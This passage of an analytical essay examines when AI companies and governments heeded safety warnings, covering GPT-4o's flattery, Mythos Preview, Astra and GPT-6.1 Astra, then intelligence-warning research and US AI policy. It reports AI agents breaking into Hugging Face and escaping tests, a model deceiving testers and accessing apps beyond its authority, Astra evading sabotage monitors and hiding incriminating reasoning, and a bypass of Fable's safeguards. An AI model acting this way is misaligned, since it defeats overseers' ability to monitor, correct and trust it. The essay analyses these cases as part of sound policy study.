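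The user trial deserved less weight than OpenAI gave it. During training, the company had started to reward the model partly for users' thumbs-up ratings, and it believes this helped weaken the main reward that had kept flattery in check. OpenAI uses the same kind of ratings to judge its user trials. A more flattering model and a more helpful one would both get more thumbs-ups, so OpenAI couldn't tell from a good score which one it had built.

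Whether the testers' unease justified a delay also depends on how often they feel uneasy about sound updates, which OpenAI hasn't published. Suppose one update in 20 has a serious fault, and testers feel uneasy about 60% of the faulty updates and 15% of the sound ones. Their unease then raises the chance of a serious fault from 5% to 17%. At that chance, a delay that would let OpenAI find and fix the fault is worthwhile if a bad launch would do at least six times as much harm as the delay. OpenAI already had a version that worked, so waiting a week would probably have done little harm.

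### Mythos Preview

Early in training, Anthropic already expected Mythos Preview to be unusually capable. According to the system card, it spent 24 hours checking an early version for signs of misalignment before letting staff use it widely, the first time it had done such a check. Staff began using the model on 24 February 2026. In tests, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic decided to give it only to a small number of partners, who would use it to find and fix flaws in their software. The partners included Amazon Web Services, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Anthropic announced no plans to sell the model more widely.

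Anthropic states in a footnote to the system card that its safety framework did not require this. The framework covers only the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or to the stability of the world, and Anthropic judged those risks to be low. A wave of break-ins at hospitals and banks could do enormous damage without reaching that level. Two months earlier, the company had also dropped its general commitment to pause dangerous development.

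In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version with extra safeguards. *Behold Mythos!* describes how Anthropic offered the less restricted Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners first.

### Astra

OpenAI had two reasons to slow down in the summer of 2026. On 20 July it was dealing with the discovery that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Then, on the night of 6 August, it concluded from new tests that it could not rule out that Astra, which had played no part in the break-in, had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

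The two reasons seem to have led to different measures. OpenAI halted reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by earning rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It says the halt followed the break-in and that it used the time to secure its training systems. The finding about Astra led it to pause any work on that model that didn't meet stricter security rules, and to monitor the model whenever it used tools. But OpenAI gave both events as reasons for slowing down, so outsiders can't fully separate their effects.

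The largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, less than six weeks after OpenAI discovered the break-in. On 1 September some smaller experimental runs were still on hold.

By then OpenAI had stronger evidence about Astra. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on it than the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and in one attack it used two flaws that nobody had reported. In a separate expert assessment, Astra built an attack that could run commands on a computer once the browser opened a file.

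OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards while a Critical model is in development but sets no length for a pause. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 edition, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to a model reaching the Critical threshold. OpenAI did more than the framework strictly required when it acted before it was sure that Astra had crossed that threshold.

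OpenAI said the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that monitoring needed about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

On 3 September OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra, first to a limited set of organizations, with paying ChatGPT customers to follow within days (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). OpenAI limited access to the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. It acknowledged that this would stop some businesses and agencies from using Astra to fix their own security flaws (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026).

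### GPT-6.1 Astra

Less than four weeks later, OpenAI confirmed that it had abandoned the October launch of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less lazy but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and telling users what it had done. Geo News' *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* (2026), a Reuters story, also cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model had been more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests.

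OpenAI hasn't published the scores or the pass mark. After the GPT-4o episode, it promised to let deception and unreliability block a launch even when user trials looked good. Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra fits that promise, although nobody at OpenAI has publicly said the promise was the reason.

OpenAI probably lost little by cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. It had released two other models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, only the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*), and customers could keep using GPT-6 Astra. When a company releases new versions this often, cancelling one may only mean waiting for the next.

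### Five possible explanations

| Possible explanation | GPT-4o (overridden) | Mythos Preview | Astra | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold set in advance | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| Measurements of the danger itself | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, but unpublished |
| Recent public accident | None cited | None cited | Yes | Yes |
| Low cost of delay | Probably | No | No | Probably |
| Benefit from looking careful | Little | Yes | Yes | Some |

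Low cost is the weakest explanation for why companies acted on some warnings and overrode others. GPT-4o was probably the cheapest of the four to delay, but OpenAI released it anyway, and the company later accepted a far larger cost to slow Astra. A low cost may still have made it easier to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra.

A threshold set in advance wasn't necessary either, since Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview without one. Having one probably did help with Astra. OpenAI reached a conclusion one night and made a public announcement the next day, without first having to argue about whether hacking ability mattered. But thresholds had not always worked so well at OpenAI, which had read its own rules narrowly when GPT-5.3-Codex reached the High level in February 2026.

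OpenAI may have been more cautious in August than in February because of the summer's accidents. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's test agents had escaped at least three times in three weeks. But Astra was also more dangerous than GPT-5.3-Codex, which could have made the company more cautious even without an accident. Anthropic cited no public accident when it restricted Mythos Preview.

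In all four cases, whether the company acted on the warning matched whether it had measured the danger itself. OpenAI had tested GPT-4o, but not for sycophancy. With the other three models, staff had tested for the fault or ability that worried them.

But another finding about Astra suggests that measurement isn't enough. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. It was less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and when testers told it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage, it could sometimes do so without the monitors noticing. OpenAI released Astra anyway, pointing out that it had mostly seen this when testers told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. Those are reasonable arguments, but OpenAI's safety framework has no threshold for how hard a model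 may be to monitor, so nobody had to show that the decline was acceptable. Companies may be more likely to act on a measurement if a rule already specifies the response, or if executives can easily picture the harm, as they can with a model that breaks into web browsers.

Executives may also have thought the GPT-4o problem was minor. OpenAI says it learned from the episode how many people relied on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. If its leaders had underestimated the harm, they could have taken the testers seriously and still thought the launch was worth the risk. That explanation fits all four cases about as well as measurement does.

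With so few cases, one of the five explanations could easily fit by luck. Suppose none of them mattered, and each was equally likely to be present or absent in any case. Each would then have a one in 16 chance of matching all four outcomes, and the chance that at least one of the five would match is 28%. The cases also aren't independent. Three come from OpenAI, and two of those involve closely related models less than two months apart. The only warning that a company overrode is also the oldest, so any general increase in caution between 2025 and 2026 would produce the same pattern.

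The four cases also cannot show how often companies override their testers. The public knows about the doubts over GPT-4o because the update failed in front of millions of people and OpenAI then explained why. Companies have good reason, however, to publicize the models they hold back.

### Were the pauses real?

Sceptics can point out that OpenAI released Astra only 27 days after saying it might be critically dangerous. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's smaller training runs continued while the largest was on hold. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observes that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some releases but "neither is stopping".

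The caution also brought attention to powerful new products. On the day of the release, OpenAI said Astra surpassed Anthropic's best models and came meaningfully close to artificial general intelligence, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). The caution may have helped politically too, because a company that slows down voluntarily can tell politicians they don't need to force it. While OpenAI was pausing work on Astra, members of Congress were promoting an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to a news report on the website of Rep. Lieu's office.

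But looking careful can also be bad for business. OpenAI's caution gave a competitor something to boast about when Anthropic said its own safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that had made OpenAI pause. Semafor reported that Mythos's abilities had brought Anthropic regulatory scrutiny.

A short pause can be long enough if the company uses it to fix the problem. Astra looks safer than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's tests, but the results don't show how much the pause contributed. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests in a test where people tried to trick it, compared with 59% for Sol. In another test, modelled on the break-in at Hugging Face, Sol without its usual safeguards tried to attack the surrounding security systems 56% of the time, while Astra never did. OpenAI credits some of these large improvements to work that began long before the pause. Six days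 after the release, it also added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of failures in such tests does not prove the model is reliable.

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to give defenders a head start, and a temporary restriction could achieve that. The best test of the restriction would be how many serious flaws the partners fixed before Anthropic released a public version.

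A company can be both worried about a model and hoping for good publicity. Suppose holding the model back for a month costs $300 million and halves a possible harm of $20 billion, of which the company would bear 5%. The delay is worthwhile for society if the chance of harm is above 3%, but for the company only if it is above 60%. If looking careful earned the company $100 million in goodwill, its threshold would fall to 40%. The goodwill would have to be worth $285 million to bring the threshold down to society's 3%. Publicity can therefore make restraint more likely, but a company whose restraint depends on it may stop being careful when the public loses interest.

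A delay that a company doesn't advertise is better evidence that it is worried. The closest example is the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, which the *Wall Street Journal* reported before OpenAI confirmed it. The news came shortly before OpenAI's developer conference, where a launch would have been much better publicity, though OpenAI may have hoped that the story would make it look responsible.

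## How a warning travels inside a government

Companies sometimes pass their warnings on to governments, as OpenAI did when it told the White House about Astra. Inside a government, analysts, advisers and several departments may handle a warning before it reaches a minister, who also has to deal with hospitals, budgets and wars. Much of the research on how officials respond to warnings is about surprise attacks and foreign conflicts.

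### Signals and noise

In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), Roberta Wohlstetter asked why Japan's attack in December 1941 surprised a government that was reading Japanese diplomatic codes. She distinguished signals, which are clues that point to a particular danger, from noise, the irrelevant or misleading information around them. American officials had plenty of signals. In September 1941, for example, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into areas and report which ships lay in each. That message stands out in hindsight, but at the time Tokyo was also asking about ships in other ports, and most American officials expected Japan to strike in South-East Asia.

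Stricter filtering reduces false warnings, but it can also screen out real ones. Suppose an agency receives 10,000 reports a year, ten of which point to real dangers. An analyst who recognizes nine of the ten but wrongly flags 2% of the other reports will send the minister about 209 warnings, of which only 4% will be right. A stricter analyst who recognizes only five of the ten but wrongly flags just 0.2% of the other reports will send about 25 warnings, of which 20% will be right. The minister will probably trust the stricter analyst more, even though that analyst misses half of the dangers.

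### Failures that no reform prevents

In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the political scientist Richard Betts argued that the worst mistakes usually happen when leaders hear a correct estimate and dismiss it. He blamed major failures more on leaders' psychology than on analysts missing the evidence. He also argued that no reorganization can prevent every failure, because the evidence is ambiguous and reforms weaken over time. Many remedies also cause new problems. For example, leaders may stop listening to analysts who always report the worst case, and they may not know enough to judge which of several rival experts is right.

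After Egypt and Syria surprised Israel in October 1973, the historian Avi Shlaim proposed several reforms, including an intelligence adviser for the prime minister and a central unit to evaluate evidence. Betts pointed out that the United States already had equivalents and hadn't foreseen the war either. A simple rule about whom to trust wouldn't have worked either. In 1973 officials disregarded warning signs because the signs contradicted finished analyses. In the Cyprus crisis a year later, American decision makers made the opposite mistake by concentrating on the latest raw reports.

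An earlier false alarm had also damaged the credibility of Israel's chief of staff, David Elazar, the person best placed to object. Israel's commanders had thought an attack more likely in May 1973 than they did in October, but none came in May. As a result, Elazar could not persuade his colleagues in October, when he was right. Betts learned this from another scholar in a private communication, so it is weaker evidence than the experiments on false alarms, but it is consistent with them.

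Betts also repeats a story, possibly invented, about a British Foreign Office researcher who denied every prediction of war from 1903 to 1950 and boasted of being wrong only twice. With one forecast a year, he would have been right about 96% of the time but missed both world wars.

Some failures may be inevitable and others preventable, but Betts thought better procedures could help only marginally, according to a review of his later book *Enemies of Intelligence* (Dujmovic 2007). Wirtz (2024), in *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, describes a paradox in which accurate signals always exist before a major failure, yet failures keep happening. If that is right, governments also need protection that works without a warning, such as hospitals that can run on paper when hackers shut down their computers.

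### What makes a warning persuasive

Christoph Meyer, who studies European politics, doubts that leaders deserve most of the blame. He had noticed how often the media claimed after a disaster that officials had ignored excellent warnings, according to King's College London's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded?* (2019). With Chiara De Franco and Florian Otto, he examined what three governments and three international organizations had heard before the conflicts in Rwanda (1994), Darfur (2003), Georgia (2008) and Ukraine (2014).

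Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019) conclude in *When Are Warnings Heeded and What Can Warners Do?* that earlier researchers counted too many documents as warnings. Most of the reports were not clearly written as warnings, or their warnings were buried among caveats and routine news.

A cable sent from Rwanda before the genocide began in April 1994 shows the difficulty. On 11 January of that year Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the United Nations peacekeepers there, told headquarters that an informant had described preparations to kill Tutsi, up to 1,000 in 20 minutes. The subject line was "Request for protection for informant", and Dallaire added that the information might be a trap. He also said he wanted to raid a weapons store. Headquarters refused, partly because it feared a repeat of the disaster in Somalia three months earlier.

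In *A Theory of Conflict Warning as Persuasion in Foreign Policy*, Meyer and colleagues distinguish three claims that a warning may contain: what is likely to happen, why it matters to the recipient, and what the recipient could do. An official warning about AI might report that a new model can find flaws in a certain kind of software, that the country's hospitals use that software, and that they could repair it within a month. A minister who hears only that the model is good at hacking has to work out why that matters to the country and what to do about it.

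Six factors best explained which warnings persuaded people: how hard the case was to diagnose, how much the government had at stake, how capable and credible its own analysts and diplomats were, whether a few highly credible outsiders took up the cause, how many other issues were competing for attention, and which policies the government already favoured. Advisers can improve their credibility over several years, but they can do little about other crises that compete for attention.

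*How to warn* (Meyer and Otto, 2016) advises people outside government to get to know the right officials and adapt each warning to its recipient. Outsiders who can't offer credible advice should concentrate on accurate reporting, because a poor proposal can damage trust in good evidence. An AI tester who understands a model but not the electricity grid should therefore probably leave emergency planning to others.

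Like Betts, Meyer and colleagues studied cases that ended badly, so their research offers little evidence about warnings that officials were right to reject. Their disagreement with Betts is also smaller than it first appears. In a later study of Germany, Meyer, Michaels and colleagues (2021) link the surprises that German leaders suffered in the early 2010s partly to the leaders' limited openness to expert warnings.

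### From analyst to minister

Suppose an analyst estimates a 5% chance that criminals will use AI to shut down a hospital network within two years, and adds two pages of caveats. An adviser who has only half a page to brief the minister writes that such an attack is "unlikely but possible". If a safeguard is worth its cost at any probability above 2%, the minister can't tell from that phrase whether to fund it.

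Even the people who write a warning may disagree about what its words mean. In 1951 American intelligence officials called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of them, meant a probability of about 65%, but a State Department reader took it to be much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what probability they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

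Officials then have to find time for the warning. Betts, who was briefly a junior staffer at the National Security Council, wrote that even he never had time to read every relevant analysis. A minister who can push only three difficult measures through parliament in a year may reasonably leave out a worthwhile fourth. But officials can also keep postponing a 5% risk because it has no deadline, and turn to work that does, such as a budget, even when the risk matters more.

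Short terms of office make waiting more attractive. Suppose a security programme would cost $150 million now and halve a 1% annual chance of a $10 billion loss. It would be a good investment over ten years, preventing about $467 million of expected harm. But a minister who expects to leave in two years, and cares only about that period, sees a benefit of just under $100 million and turns it down, and a successor might do the same.

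It may also be unclear which department is responsible for acting on a warning. In January 2000 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) learned that Khalid al-Mihdhar, later one of the hijackers of 11 September 2001, had an American visa. By March it knew that his companion Nawaf al-Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. It did not ask the State Department to put them on a watch list until August 2001. The CIA tracked terrorists abroad and the Federal Bureau of Investigation tracked them at home, but neither had clearly taken responsibility for following these two men into the United States. An AI attack on hospitals could similarly concern the ministries of health, technology and the interior, and each might expect another to pay for the defence.

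### Why events persuade more than forecasts

A focusing event is a sudden, visible harm that moves an issue up the political agenda. The political scientist Thomas Birkland, who developed the idea, stressed that the public and policymakers learn of such events at almost the same time, so officials can't set the news aside as they can a forecast. An event can have this effect without killing anyone if it suggests that worse could follow. In 1946 the American research group RAND predicted that the first satellite would affect the world much as the atomic bomb had, and in 1955 the Soviet Union announced that it planned to launch one. Neither the prediction nor the announcement caused much alarm in Washington. Within a year of Sputnik's launch in October 1957, Congress had created the space agency NASA and passed a major education act.

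Some of this response makes sense, because an accident is evidence. Suppose officials think that a certain kind of accident happens in either 1% or 10% of years, and consider the two rates equally likely. They should expect a 5.5% chance of an accident next year. If one then happens, they should raise their estimate for the following year to 9.2%. That estimate is less than double the earlier one, but political attention may grow a hundredfold.

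Blame helps to explain the difference, because officials who spend money on prevention risk looking foolish until an accident makes it look negligent not to. Voters also encourage officials to wait. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness, although the two researchers estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage.

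Attention isn't enough to change policy. John Kingdon, another political scientist, argued that governments act when a recognized problem, a workable proposal and favourable politics come together, and that such opportunities close quickly. A forecast that doesn't persuade officials can therefore still be useful if it leads someone to write a plan they can use after an accident.

The event doesn't determine which plan officials choose, however. Sputnik led the United States to race harder. After a serious AI attack, one government might restrict powerful models while another funded more of them for defence. Officials also tend to prepare for a repeat of the last disaster. Waiting for an event is tolerable for dangers that start small, such as a new kind of fraud, but not for those that could kill millions the first time they occur.

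### Experiments on real officials

Unlike historical cases, experiments can show what would have happened if officials had received different information. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) describes two experiments in Brazil, where mayors have considerable power over local policy. In one, 764 officials from 579 municipalities, most of them mayors, guessed how much a programme for young children would raise test scores. They then learned the location and size of one of four studies, chosen at random, and could bid for its results with tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States. On average, they bid tickets worth about $36.

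On average, officials who saw the results moved about a third of the way from their own guess towards the study's finding. They moved 31% of the way if the programme had done worse than they expected and 33% if it had done better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About a quarter didn't move at all. Officials gave more weight to larger studies, but probably not enough. One American study was 38 times as large as another, so under simple assumptions they should have given it 38 times as much weight relative to their own guess. They gave it only about five times as much.

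The other experiment measured whether mayors acted on evidence. At a convention in 2016, Hjort and colleagues invited 881 of 1,818 mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on evidence that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. About 38% of the invited mayors came. Interviewers telephoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later, without knowing which mayors had been invited. Of the municipalities whose mayors were not invited, 32% were using reminder letters. Attending the session raised the likelihood of using them by about 10 percentage points, with an uncertainty range from roughly zero to 21. Because most invited mayors did not attend, the invitation itself raised the likelihood by only about four points.

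Mayors who could not run again responded about as much as the others, which suggests they didn't need the prospect of re-election to act on evidence. The result doesn't show how officials with little time left in office would respond, because these mayors were also about to begin a four-year term. Tax officials who worked for the mayors also had more accurate beliefs about the letters, so the information had spread through the administration.

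The session had most of what Meyer and colleagues recommend. A trusted association of municipalities hosted it, the mayors wanted more revenue, and the presenter showed them a sample letter they could copy. Reminder letters are cheap and uncontroversial. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a recommendation alone might have worked just as well, and that changing beliefs may have less effect on expensive or politically sensitive policies. Acting on a warning to delay a profitable technology would be both expensive and politically sensitive.

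Vivalt and Coville (2023) found more bias in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*. They surveyed 400 people by video call and at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops and offices. About a fifth were government policymakers, mostly middle-ranking, and the rest were aid staff and researchers. Policymakers expected development programmes to work better than researchers did, and were more certain of it, though they knew less about the programmes.

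Participants assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a programme on school enrolment. They then saw invented results that were, at random, two points better or worse than they had predicted, sometimes with a wide or narrow margin of error. On average, participants closed about 17 percentage points more of the gap between their guess and the new result when the news was good than when it was bad. When Vivalt and Coville excluded answers that overshot the new result or moved away from it, the difference fell to about eight points and could have been due to chance.

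Participants also paid too little attention to margins of error. Vivalt and Coville estimate that after six studies, a typical participant would overestimate the programme's effect by about 9%, relative to the evidence, and have a range of uncertainty 31% too narrow. The biases didn't differ significantly between policymakers and researchers. People did better when they saw a study's sample size instead of the equivalent margin of error, so a minister might understand the result of an AI test better if the report stated how many times the test was run.

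In another part of the survey, participants divided real money between cash grants, school meals and further research, knowing that Vivalt and Coville would carry out one person's choice. When the evidence on cash grants had wide margins of error, participants gave the grants 8.4 percentage points less and research 5.7 points more. Officials do something similar when they answer an uncertain warning by ordering another study, which is sensible if the study can finish in time.

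The two experiments may have produced conflicting results on good and bad news because their participants differed, or because both were imprecise. Officials may also differ in which evidence they consider relevant. Nakajima (2021) found that American education officials preferred studies from places like their own, whereas the Brazilian officials gave studies from developing countries no extra weight.

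None of these experiments was about AI, and the bad news in them was mild. A mayor loses very little by learning that a preschool programme works less well than expected. A closer test would be to give officials the same forecast about AI from a company, a university or a government laboratory, with or without a proposed response, and check a year later what they had done.

### The interested messenger

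Much of the evidence about AI risk comes from companies that may profit from alarm or reassurance. Officials have good reason to discount these companies' claims, but they can make the mistake of also discounting sources that don't share the companies' motives. In April 1941 Winston Churchill warned Joseph Stalin about German troop movements. Stalin suspected a trick, which was reasonable because Britain badly wanted the Soviet Union in the war. But he also dismissed reports from his own spies, who had no such motive, and Germany invaded in June.

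Officials can also act on a false warning. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the American government relied on a defector code-named Curveball, who described mobile laboratories for biological weapons. He later admitted that he had made them up to help bring down Saddam Hussein. Meyer points out in *Over- and under-reaction to transboundary threats* that overreacting can do as much harm as underreacting, although intelligence researchers have concentrated on governments that did too little.

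Suppose an official thinks there is a 5% chance that a new model is dangerous. An independent laboratory issues warnings for 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, so its warning should raise the official's estimate to 32%. A company that enjoys the attention issues warnings for 90% of its dangerous models and 60% of its safe ones, so its warning should raise the estimate to only 7%. The warning would be evidence of safety only if the company were more likely to warn about safe models than dangerous ones. An official who ignores the company should still put the risk at 5%. If a precaution is worth taking whenever the risk is above 2%, the official should take it whoever gives the warning.

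The same reasoning applies to reassurance. If a company in a hurry to sell would call 95% of its safe models safe, but also 70% of its dangerous ones, its assurance should lower the estimated chance that a model is dangerous only from 5% to 3.7%.

A company may have different motives for different claims. It may attract investors by predicting that AI will soon be enormously powerful, gain an advantage by warning about careless rivals, and win customers by calling its own product safe. Officials should ask how the company benefits from each claim. OpenAI's admission that its agents had broken into Hugging Face is more believable because it hurt the company's reputation. But Hugging Face had already announced the attack, so OpenAI may have expected the truth to come out.

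The motives behind a claim matter less when someone else can check it. If a company reports that its model has found a flaw in a web browser, the browser's maker can look for the flaw. Nobody can check a forecast about the models of 2030 that way, so officials have to rely more on the forecaster's record and on whether people with different interests agree.

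## What governments did with warnings about AI from 2023 to 2026

In 2023 governments had little evidence except forecasts, because no frontier AI model had yet caused a major accident. That May, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". By late 2026, governments also had alarming test results and several break-ins by AI agents to consider.

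### The first American order and the Bletchley summit

On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. It used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make developers of the most powerful systems report their safety test results to the government, according to the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024). This duty was binding and based almost entirely on forecasts, but it covered only reporting. A company that found a dangerous ability could still release the model after telling the government.

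Two days later the British government opened a summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union (EU) agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). They acknowledged "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and were especially concerned about risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology. But they only "encouraged" companies to be open about how they would measure and control these risks, and asked one another to consider a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation.

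Two days was too little time for 28 countries to write a treaty, so the lack of binding duties doesn't prove that they disbelieved the warnings. The summit also led to the international scientific reports that Yoshua Bengio chairs. A second summit followed in Seoul in May 2024. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists leaders of ten countries and the EU, but not China. The leaders presented safety, innovation and inclusivity as connected goals. Sixteen companies also promised to publish safety frameworks. These promises were also voluntary, and some of the companies have since weakened their frameworks.

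### The Gladstone report

The brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris began briefing American officials about AI in 2021. According to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, many of those officials agreed that the risks were significant but said another team or department was responsible for them. Late that year the brothers found a State Department bureau that already dealt with nuclear, chemical and biological dangers. It wanted a report to help it decide whether to deal with AI too. In November 2022 it gave a $250,000 contract to Gladstone AI, the brothers' four-person company.

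Gladstone delivered a 247-page report on 26 February 2024, after talking to more than 200 people. The executive summary of *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) warned that enemies might steal AI systems and use them as weapons, and that developers might lose control of what they built. It proposed temporary safeguards, then a federal agency to license AI development, then an international treaty. According to TIME, the most drastic proposals were that Congress make it a crime to train a model with more than a set amount of computing power, perhaps just above what GPT-4 had needed, and possibly jail people who published the inner workings of powerful models.

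A State Department official confirmed to CNN that the department had commissioned the report but stressed that it did not represent the government's views (Egan, *AI could pose 'extinction-level' threat to humans and the US must intervene*). A White House spokesperson said Biden's order was already the most significant action any government had taken on AI. The State Department never told TIME whether it had added AI to the bureau's list.

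Officials had good reasons to reject the limit on computing power. It would have banned nearly every leading model released since. It might also have prevented less harm than it seemed to, because other countries could have continued development and better methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability. Gladstone acknowledged both problems. The company also had an interest in the outcome, since it trained officials in AI and recommended more such training.

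The evidence about probability was weak. Gladstone had asked experts at frontier AI companies how likely it was that an AI incident with "global and irreversible effects" would occur in 2024, and their answers ranged from 4% to 20%. No such incident happened, but that doesn't show the estimates were wrong, since even the highest implied an 80% chance of no incident. Gladstone itself called the estimates informal and probably biased.

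These objections don't apply to the cheaper proposals, which included an office to monitor AI progress, an agreed list of warning signs and contingency plans for AI incidents. Suppose the list and the plans cost $20 million and would reduce the harm from a $10 billion incident by 5%. They would be worth the money if the chance of such an incident was above 4%. An official could reasonably have thought the limit on computing power was absurd and still paid for the plans.

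Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research group, told TIME that the US government was very unlikely to outlaw large training runs "absent some kind of exogenous shock". As he predicted, no American government has adopted such a limit.

### Paris and the renamed institutes

The Republican platform of 2024 promised to repeal Biden's order because it "hinders AI Innovation". No new evidence about the danger prompted this change in policy. President Donald Trump repealed the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, so the duty to report test results lasted less than 15 months. Three days later he told officials to end the other measures Biden's administration had taken to regulate advanced models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*.

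At the next summit, in Paris that February, the American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said, and he warned that heavy regulation could kill a growing industry. About 60 countries signed the closing statement, but the United States and Britain refused. Britain said the text lacked practical clarity about international governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

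Days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute would concentrate on crime and national security, including chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and would stop working on bias and free speech. In June 2025 the United States renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that people had used regulation "under the guise of national security" and that such standards would no longer limit innovators.

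The new names show what each government wanted the public to hear, but the testing continued. By June 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had all agreed to let the American centre test their models for national security risks before release.

In July 2025 the White House published a plan called *Winning the Race*, which treated AI mainly as a contest with China. Kirti Gupta noted in CSIS's *Unpacking the Trump Administration's Plan to Win the AI Race* that the accompanying orders tied technological competitiveness directly to national security. Officials who think this way still worry about other dangers, but they consider losing to China the greater one, so they would slow American companies in response to a warning only if they thought the danger it described was worse. That December, Trump signed another order aimed at overriding state AI laws, which Lathrop GPM's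 *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* describes as a forerunner of the one he signed six months later.

### The June 2026 order on early access

The American government took seriously Anthropic's April 2026 announcement about the hacking abilities of Mythos Preview. According to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, the treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called an urgent meeting with leading bankers, and federal agencies rushed to get access to the model. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested licensing AI models much as the government approves new medicines.

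The White House planned to sign an order on 21 May and had invited the heads of the leading companies, but it withdrew the order at the last minute. Trump said he did not want to threaten America's lead over China, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). Technology executives had also opposed the order. The May draft would have given officials access to powerful models for up to 90 days before wider release. The version signed later allowed 30. Some people in the industry had pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

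Trump signed the shorter version on 2 June. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) directs the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Companies can choose to give the government early access to these models. The order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Its binding parts apply to the government, which had 30 days to start strengthening its own computer systems and to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws.

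The worry about China was a weak reason to shorten the wait from 90 days to 30, because American companies could have started on their next model while officials tested the current one. If they had stopped work during the tests, a 90-day wait would have used up half of a six-month lead, and a 30-day wait a sixth. Otherwise, the longer wait would have cost them sales and kept a useful tool from their customers, but it would not have brought Chinese companies 90 days closer. Participation was also voluntary in both versions, so a company that found the wait too expensive could have refused.

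### The order to withdraw two models

On 12 June, ten days after the government ruled out licensing, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its best models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the order as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

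The two sides gave different accounts of the danger. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could produce a working cyberweapon. Officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and according to Sacks, it refused. Anthropic said the tester had found a narrow trick that exposed a few minor flaws, that the government already knew of them, and that other public models could find them too.

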